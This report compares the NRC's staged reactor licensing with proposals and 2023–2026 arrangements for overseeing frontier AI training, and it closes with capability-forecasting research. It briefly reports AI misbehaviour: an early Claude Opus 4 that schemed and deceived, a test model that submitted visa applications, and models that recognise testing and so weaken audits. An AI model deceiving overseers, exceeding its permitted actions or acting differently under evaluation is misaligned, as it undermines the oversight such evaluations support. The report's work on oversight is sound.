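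Anderljung and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA as an example of how quickly models spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the model's weights, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Because Meta had already shared the weights with outsiders, the case shows how hard it is to contain a model after a limited release, but it is weaker evidence that thieves will take models during training.

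To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues also thought requiring tests partway through training might be sensible. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 94 percent agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before training. Their precedents were experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. They did not include nuclear reactors among their examples of approval during development.

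They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that licensing would be justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures seemed inadequate. They warned that premature rules could become outdated but hard to change, slow safety research and make the largest companies more powerful. An agency with too few experts might also come to depend on the companies it regulated. The NRC has had a similar problem, losing experienced reviewers to the reactor developers whose applications it reviews.

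### Nuclear methods without a general license

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who later joined Guerra in criticizing fast-track nuclear licensing, wanted AI regulators to borrow from the nuclear industry but opposed a general license. In her TIME article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) explained that nuclear regulators scrutinize every part of a plant, including its software and concrete, because small failures can combine into a disaster. Her example was a minor software bug that led to the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States.

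Khlaaf argued that, by the same logic, regulators should start with the AI systems people already use, because companies that cannot prevent discrimination or disinformation by today's models are unlikely to control more dangerous failures later. She accused AI companies of using the nuclear comparison selectively. Altman, for example, wanted licenses for powerful future models but had said that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate existing ones. Khlaaf said AI companies could immediately adopt existing methods for assessing the hardware, software and data in nuclear systems, and apply them to high-risk uses of AI.

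She opposed a general license because AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software. A law broad enough to cover them would restrict much of computing and could reserve basic building blocks for "a privileged few." She also saw no scientific basis for predicting how or when AI would reach human-level general ability, whereas physicists had studied the dangers of nuclear technology in detail since the Manhattan Project.

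Her objection is strongest against a law that defines AI loosely. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would exempt most software, but it would miss many of the existing systems she was most concerned about. Her engineering argument also gives a regulator some reason to look at a model early, because if small faults can combine, it helps to examine the training data and software before they become part of a finished product.

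### Salvador's scheme, from first meeting to release

Salvador modeled his scheme mainly on type certification, the FAA's process for approving new aircraft designs, and took some ideas from drug regulation. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration, perhaps within the Department of Energy, would run the scheme.

The process starts while the developer is still deciding what to build. The developer consults the agency informally about which features and abilities it could later show to be safe. They also discuss a timetable and start working out how to test anything unusual.

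The developer then reports how much computation it plans to use. If the plan exceeds 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), the developer needs the agency's permission to train. No model had reached that threshold when Salvador wrote. Salvador took it from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The agency could also require review of a somewhat smaller model, for instance if it had an unusual design.

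For most of these projects, the agency would appoint a board of its own officials and independent experts. The board would review an application for a training authorization, which has five parts:

1. a full description of the model, its training data and its planned use
2. a timetable for each stage of training, with the exact amount of computing
3. predictions of what the model will be able to do at successive checkpoints, with a margin of error
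4. safety measures, including frequent tests and protection against abilities somewhat beyond those the developer expects
5. security at the data centers and anywhere else the developer will keep the model

The board would examine the predictions most closely. A developer could support them with its experience of earlier models and with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training. The developer would have good reason to be accurate, because it would have to pay for unnecessary security if it predicted too much ability, and the board might stop the training run if it predicted too little. But particular skills are hard to forecast, so the board would rely most on the part of the application with the least scientific support.

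Once training began, inspectors would check that the developer was keeping to the plan. The developer would test the model at each checkpoint. If a result fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its later predictions and perhaps tighten security. It would not necessarily have to explain the result, because Salvador accepts that this may be impossible. In extreme cases, such as a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training, the board could order a pause.

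Meanwhile, the agency and the developer would agree on what the model must achieve before release and how to test it. FAA requirements can be very specific, such as the rule that an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador wants AI requirements to be measurable too, but expects early ones to depend more on general principles. The agency could add special conditions as the model developed. For example, if tests suggested the model could eventually browse the web by itself, the agency might require it to obey websites' instructions for automated visitors.

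After training, the developer would run the agreed tests and use the results to argue that the model met each requirement. The agency would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones. A developer whose model fell short could offer more evidence, ask to release it for a narrower use, or change it and repeat many of the tests. Approval would specify how the developer could release the model. Periodic tests, incident reports and inspections would follow.

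Some of these steps have close counterparts in reactor licensing:

| Step in Salvador's scheme | Closest NRC practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Informal consultation | Pre-application meetings | Few; neither kind of talk commits the regulator |
| Report of planned computing power | Letter of intent | The NRC's letter is voluntary and does not decide which projects need a license |
| Approval of a data center for future training runs | Early site permit | The data center already exists, while a site permit comes before construction |
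| Training authorization | Construction permit | The authorization includes predictions for each checkpoint |
| Tests and possible pauses during training | Inspections during construction | A partly trained model already works, while a half-built reactor does not |
| Agreement on requirements for release | Topical report on principal design criteria | NRC staff approve the criteria before construction; Salvador's agency would settle them during training |
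| Tests after training | Operating license review, or ITAAC | The AI developer would have less experience of what counts as proof |

Only the informal consultation and the agreement on requirements closely resemble NRC pre-application work. Training authorization is a formal permission, and a developer that trained a model without it would be breaking the law.

Salvador chose the FAA for its safety record. When he wrote, US commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congressional investigators later found that the FAA had not fully understood a flight-control system that Boeing made more powerful during development. Type certification can therefore miss a late change, even after decades of experience.

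Salvador acknowledges that a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally or report false test results. He also acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of what a safe model must and must not do, or reliable tests for everything on such a list. He suggests that the scheme might at first cover only release, and add approval before training later, when models become more attractive to thieves.

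### From notice to approval

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a more gradual path. US companies at the time had to notify the government of a planned frontier training run, and the proposal started from that duty.

As models became more capable, developers could go from giving notice of a training run to submitting a risk assessment before it began. The assessment would be a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, covering the model's expected abilities and risks, the security of its weights, and plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the argument or carry out the assessment themselves.

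Eventually the developer might need permission for each training run, as companies do for rocket launches and researchers do for some high-risk biological experiments. The run should not go ahead if regulators were not satisfied that the risks were low enough. Outside bodies would test the model during training, and regulators might also decide whether the developer could release it.

Belfield compares the written argument to the safety cases that nuclear companies prepare before building and operating a plant. The comparison fits Britain's generic design assessment particularly well, since it reviews claims, arguments and evidence in turn. If assessors commented before any approval was required, their comments would work much like NRC feedback on a white paper.

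Governments could enforce the rules by denying advanced chips to companies that refused oversight. Auditors could look for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be running unreported work.

Belfield expects the extra burden to be small because companies already plan training runs carefully and assess their risks. That is plausible if companies only have to submit a notice or a short assessment. Waiting for permission could cost a company much more if it had already reserved tens of thousands of chips.

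Belfield's and Salvador's proposals also depend on frontier models requiring enormous computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that requirement. A developer that learned to train a frontier model with fewer operations could stay below Salvador's threshold and avoid the process, unless the agency made an exception.

A policy brief by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, also proposes licensing, with three tiers of license for models above certain computing thresholds. A regulator would check safety before, during and after development and prohibit abilities such as unauthorized self-copying.

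### What later proposals took from the NRC

Few proposals from 2025 and 2026 draw on NRC pre-application review or design certification. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Many concern weapons, arms races or international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Newer works on domestic safety regulation examine the NRC's structure and powers as a possible model for AI oversight, and some recommend monitoring during development as well as after release. The lessons Hatz reports from these works include risk thresholds, safety culture, outside audits and incident reports, but no equivalent of a topical report or a certified design.

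In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how US courts might treat a system that required approval to train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it. They use the FAA as an example of certification and the FDA's drug reviews as an example of contact with the regulator at every stage of development. They take three things from the NRC, namely construction permits, operating licenses and the requirement for features that prevent accidents. For AI, such features could include keeping a model on computers with no outside connection.

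Mark and Scher also argue that Congress would probably have to pass a new law for any staged review, since courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such broad power under an old one. They say the law should state what a developer is entitled to and from what point in the process, so that companies know when they can challenge a refusal. They think courts would probably uphold an approval system, but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

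Two other works from 2025 use different parts of nuclear regulation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* looks for precedents for regulating models that companies use internally before release. One precedent is the test reactor, which needs NRC approval even though it will never sell power. The example appears only in an appendix, because an accident at a test reactor would usually affect a smaller area than a toxic chemical in the air or water supply. *Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it covers, but concentrates on who should pay for a disaster and on safety cases.

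*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) proposes using AI to change nuclear licensing. A reactor company's AI agents would communicate directly with the NRC's through a standard channel designed to preserve the records and legal accountability that a review requires.

### The case against nuclear-style licensing

Opponents of AI licensing see nuclear power as a warning. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends what he calls "permissionless innovation." The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes this as the view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that narrower laws should deal with specific abuses. A license to train reverses this by requiring the developer to prove that a model will be safe before anyone knows what it can do, and society loses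 whatever the model might have achieved in the meantime.

Thierer's colleague Josiah Neeley explains why a licensing agency might reject too many applications. In an interview for R Street Institute's *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, he said the NRC would not consider it a failure if no new plant ever opened. It rightly wants to prevent a meltdown, but the easiest way to do that is to have no new plants. Neeley was talking only about reactors, but the same incentive could affect an AI agency. People would blame it for approving a model that helped someone build a weapon, but hardly anyone would blame it if blocking a training run prevented a medical discovery.

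The history of reactor licensing considerably strengthens this argument. NuScale's certification cost so much that a company with less money might never have finished it. The website Live in the Future predicts a similar "nuclear scenario" for AI, in which many small rules, each reasonable by itself, add up until only companies with enormous legal budgets can innovate.

Critics have a weaker argument if they blame licensing for most of nuclear power's decline, because companies abandoned or never started most of the plants that had combined licenses. Licensing also did not reliably protect established companies. Westinghouse went bankrupt, and Kairos, a start-up, got a permit for its first test reactor.

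There is better evidence that licensing can favor an established technology, as the NRC's rules favored water-cooled reactors. Salvador's scheme could have a similar effect. A developer making a larger version of a familiar model could base its predictions on past results, while one using a new method would have less data and face more questions, even if its method were safer.

A computing threshold would spare most small companies from licensing, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would face the full process just as its costs rose sharply. Salvador and Anderljung et al. both suggest subsidies for smaller developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a different proposal, to regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models or uses. US regulators already do this in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Regulating the company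 could let officials examine how it trains its models without making every training run wait for a license.

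## What governments see of frontier models before release, 2023 to 2026

The United States, Britain and the European Union do not require a license to train a frontier model. They rely on laws, orders and voluntary agreements, most of which involve officials only when a model is almost ready for release. Of these, only a 2023 US order, which President Trump revoked, and the EU's AI Act have required companies to tell a government about a training run.

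| Arrangement | When contact begins | Compulsory? | What officials see | Power to stop anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on large training runs, 2023 to 2025 | When a company plans a run | Yes | Training plans, security measures, the company's test results | None |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | When a company knows its model will pass a computing threshold, often before training | Yes | A notice, then documents and the model itself on request | Can restrict or recall a model on the market; no clear power over training |
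| US institute's testing agreements, since 2024 | Before release | No | The model | None |
| UK institute's testing, since 2023 | Before release | No | The model | None |
| California law, since January 2026 | At release, or once staff use a model internally | Yes | Safety plans, risk summaries, incident reports | Fines only |
| New York law, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Yes | Safety plans, incident reports | Fines only |
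| US order of June 2026 | Optional talks during development; access shortly before release | No | The model, chiefly its hacking ability | None in the order |
| US export controls, June 2026 | After release, in the one case so far | Yes | Nothing extra | Took two models off the market for 19 days |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No set stage | No | No set access to models | None |
| Embedded outside evaluators, since October 2026 | Possibly during development | No | What the evaluators publish | None |

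### A short-lived duty to report training runs

President Biden signed the first of these orders on October 30, 2023. It covered companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) required these companies to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training and how they protected it from interference. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do harm. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense.

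In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter on any large training run they planned for the next six months. It had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 AI order resemble tasks in the order he revoked.

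The 2023 order gave US officials earlier notice than any federal measure since. But a company could start training without waiting for a reply, and the order gave the government no power to refuse permission. Officials received the company's test results rather than the model. Few if any models had passed the main threshold by January 2025, so there was little chance to find out whether the reports were useful.

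### What European regulators learn, and when

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses a "systemic risk," and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know before training starts whether a model will cross it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission asked developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run and to notify it then if the estimate was above the threshold.

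The Commission also used these guidelines to encourage companies to cooperate informally with the European AI Office while training such a model, so that they could comply with the Act and still release on time. The Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This is the closest equivalent in AI law to the NRC's invitation to talk early, but the guidelines say little about what a company should bring or what it would get in return.

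A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed, goes into more detail. Signatories agree to run lighter safety tests at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training, and fuller ones before release. The company runs the mid-training tests itself. It normally gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model, so regulators may not see the mid-training results for months.

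The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on August 2, 2026, according to a review of AI policy by Enterprise DNA, a data-skills training company. The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its recall. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that the Commission could order a company to stop a training run.

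Early notice of a model does not guarantee early access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Commission did not confirm until June 1 that it had agreed with Anthropic on access, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. It had to negotiate because its enforcement powers were still two months away. The next model of this kind will be a better test of what the Act can achieve.

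### Testing agreements in Washington and London

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon founded a counterpart. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their technical staff test models that companies choose to share, but neither body is a regulator.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institutes examined the models' biological and hacking abilities, among others, and cautioned that they had limited time and resources.

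Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) describes reviews covering cybersecurity, misuse and wider risks to national security. The agreements remain voluntary and include joint research as well as tests, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

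These agreements let officials test a working model themselves, which the 2023 order did not. Officials can find weaknesses the company missed, and the company can fix them before release. But "before release" could mean anything from six days to six months ahead. The agreements, as publicly described, don't guarantee access to checkpoints during training, and a company that dislikes the results can release the model anyway.

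### California and New York

California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days.

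Large developers also have to send that office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California may therefore learn something about a model that the company's staff are using but the public is not. The state does not receive notice of training runs themselves, and its officials do not approve anything.

New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it does not require them to get permission to train a model either.

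### The offer of June 2026

Mythos's hacking ability pushed the Trump administration toward closer contact with developers. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, would lead the technical work. It would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and its director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

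A developer taking part could ask the government whether a model still under development was likely to be covered. It could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." It could also help choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before its public release.

The order therefore sets out two points of contact. The first, determining whether a model is covered, is the only one that clearly falls within the development period. A company might have to share a checkpoint to get an answer, but the order does not require it to. The second, the access period, comes near the end. News reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release, but the order counts back from the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier.

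An early draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected to that and called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). His argument makes commercial sense, but the shorter period means officials will probably see a model after its developer has settled most of its design and training. With 90 days, they might have seen it during post-training, when its behavior is easier to change.

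The order expressly rules out any mandatory license or approval for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a website on national security law, argues that Trump had no choice, since the order cites no law under which he could have required either. The law firm Crowell & Moring still considers the order the government's most far-reaching move into the AI market so far, and its *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* ranks it above Biden's in breadth. That ranking is fair for how much of a model officials may see, but Biden's order was compulsory and started earlier.

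### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft and officials were talking to many more companies. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would broadcast them. The companies at a White House meeting that week accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the public could not find out which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

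The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published test of hacking ability would show attackers what the government worries about and let developers train their models to pass it. Those reasons do not apply to the procedure. Tech Policy Press points out that outsiders do not know when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when the time runs out. It calls for a fixed time limit, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

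### Two releases that the government held up

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. These controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls less than three weeks later and that Fable 5 returned to public use on July 1.

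Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities. On June 26, at the government's request, it opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default," according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

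Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that no single step created it, but that the export controls made clear what might happen to a company that refused a "voluntary" request. He made a similar case in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare that focuses on what the unpublished framework leaves unclear, including which models it covers.

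Critics on the right had reached the same view by June. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, calls the result "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in its post *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The two cases support that description, at least for the summer of 2026. One company lost access to its market, and two weeks later its main rival held back a product because officials asked. It is less certain that this is a lasting system. Conner relies partly on an implied threat, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as its government contracts.

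Commentators also disagree about the motive. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic for a dispute over military uses of its models. The evidence for this is circumstantial, but without published criteria the government cannot easily disprove it. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and the commentary agrees but calls this version of that power "arbitrary."

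Conner wants Congress to write the criteria into law and let companies challenge a restriction in court. He cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

In both cases, the US government acted after the company had trained the model. Anthropic had already released Fable 5, and OpenAI had a finished model and a launch date. The strongest power the government has used on a frontier model therefore took effect when it was most expensive for the company, with customers using the model or waiting for it.

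### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Some reports list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

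The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. The White House announced the deadlines on December 3, after its AI task force met with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

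The safety teams and auditors could look at models in training, since the published commitments do not limit them to finished models. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the commitments do not require anyone to show the government a checkpoint or test result.

The task force is also planning a system for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and similar problems. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A reporting system could therefore alert officials to problems with a model before its release, but only after something has gone wrong. The task force did not discuss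 new laws or rules at its first meeting.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now see more of unfinished models than most officials do. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version. The warning came while Anthropic could still change the model. Anthropic trained it further and reported that the problem was much reduced in the version it released.

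Developers have since shared more of their internal work. In February and March 2026 the nonprofit METR ran a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside companies would act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering.

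In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, comparing them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is apt for how much the evaluators can see, but a bank examiner works for the government and can back an order to change course with legal force. METR can publish its findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions and can end the arrangement, but it cannot veto METR's reports.

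OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo and two other research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each group agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI, so it can watch a training run only if OpenAI has agreed to that.

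## Whether the NRC's staged review would fit a training run

NRC staff can approve parts of a reactor design years before the company applies for a license. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can study unfinished models, but they cannot approve anything. An AI regulator could in principle copy most of the NRC's steps, but whether they would work depends on how much anyone can know about a model before training ends and how quickly the regulator can respond.

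### Matching the NRC's tools to a training run

A regulatory engagement plan would become a training plan, telling the regulator how large the model will be, what data and computing power it will use, when checkpoints will be saved for testing, and which questions the developer wants to discuss first. Writing the plan would take little effort, but its schedule would go out of date faster than a reactor designer's. Even the start date can change. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI improving itself, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

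A topical report could cover a developer's security plan or one of its test methods. The security plan is easier to approve in advance because the controls on networks, staff and data centers needed to protect a model's weights from theft change little from one model to the next. Several training runs could therefore cite the same approval.

A test method depends more on the model. A developer might ask the regulator to approve a test of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, including how hard testers must try to bring out the ability and what score would call for stronger safeguards. But the test may stop working on a later model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects today's main ways of auditing models to become less reliable as models improve, partly because models will more often recognize that they are being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI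 proposes "common limits" for training, but*). An AI regulator could approve the test with conditions, as the NRC does, and limit it to models up to a stated level of ability.

The counterpart of a readiness assessment is an outside review of a draft safety case, the developer's structured argument that a model is acceptably safe. METR did something similar for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's evaluators read a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report. A regulator could conduct such a review before the developer finishes its safety case. NRC staff, however, compare a draft application with regulations that list what it must contain. An AI regulator would first have to decide how much evidence a safety case needs.

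ITAAC, the checks on a finished plant, would become tests of the finished model. Some of the checks would transfer well. An inspector could confirm that the developer stores the weights where it said it would, that the promised safeguards are on, and that the model on sale is the one the testers examined. But ITAAC only have to show that a plant matches a design the NRC has already judged safe, as the tank-draining test did at Vogtle. No analysis of a model's design can establish how often the model can fail to refuse dangerous requests and still be safe, so tests of the finished model have to supply most of the safety evidence.

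Design certification, which would become approval of a model family, is the stage that fits AI worst. AI is easier to certify in one respect, because a developer can copy a model exactly, while builders at Vogtle kept departing from the approved drawings. But successive models in a family differ in capability. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. An approval based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have ended up covering 3.7 Sonnet, a considerably more capable model.

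A regulator could borrow the NRC's tiers and let the developer update an approved model freely until a test shows that the model has exceeded an agreed limit. The NRC screens small design changes mostly through engineering analysis, but an AI developer would have to train the new version to find out whether the change was small.

### How much developers can predict

Critics of the comparison correctly say that engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior from its design, while developers measure a model's abilities after training it. Nuclear engineers start from well-tested physics, whereas AI developers mostly extrapolate from earlier and smaller models. But calculation is not always enough for reactors either. Westinghouse needed scaled-down physical models to check its predictions for the AP600, and NuScale could not show that its main computer program predicted unstable flow in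 its steam generators.

They are best at predicting pretraining loss, which measures, before post-training begins, how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains its uses and limits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for completing tasks well.

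Those gains can be large. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A regulator who ranked these models by loss would have worried most about GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound," and the upper bound matters more to a regulator worried about danger.

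Even an accurate forecast of loss does not reveal which skills will appear. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" as OpenAI's loss falls to around 0.68 to 0.70, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about past models in a comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026): "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where."

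Trends can also break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to figures for OpenAI's models and found that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier line would have badly underestimated the models of late 2026. A developer forecasting its own next run has better information, because it can train small models with the new method first.

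### Forecasting particular skills

Small models often cannot do the hard tasks that regulators care about. If every small model scores near zero, the scores give no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a partial way around this by giving the models help. They revealed part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each next word. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that failed completely without it. The researchers then fitted one curve to model size and help together:

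accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of computing power or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A sets the highest accuracy the curve can reach, L and F set the floor, and the β values set how much each input matters. To predict how a large model will do without help, the researchers enter its C and set H to zero.

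One test used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the score on grade-school math problems of a model trained with a thousand times more. The larger model got 25.9 percent right. The new method's prediction was within 3 percentage points of that, while the usual method's was 13 points too low. In another case, with data from only two small models, the usual method predicted a score near 100 percent when the true score was 12 percent. Across several model families and three sets of questions, the new method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

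That is a substantial improvement, but the method needs questions with verified worked solutions, which math problems have. A regulator who wanted to forecast help with a biological weapon would need something like a recipe for one. The forecasts also benefited from several training runs at each small size. With only one run per size, the average error of forecasts made with the stronger model's help rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 on the grade-school problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test their method on safety evaluations.

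An average across tasks can hide the result on the one task that matters. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of about 2 percent. They also found that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on some.

During a run, a developer has more evidence because it can examine the model itself. An unfinished model usually cannot operate the tools that a coding agent uses, so a full test would only produce failures. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, took successful runs by finished agents and found the step at which the code first passed its tests. They then showed an unfinished model everything up to that step and checked whether it could recognize or produce a correct next move. Across ten pairs of models, the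 resulting rankings closely matched how the finished versions later performed, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. HumanEval, a common programming test, had a correlation of −0.39, which means it tended to rank the models in the wrong order.

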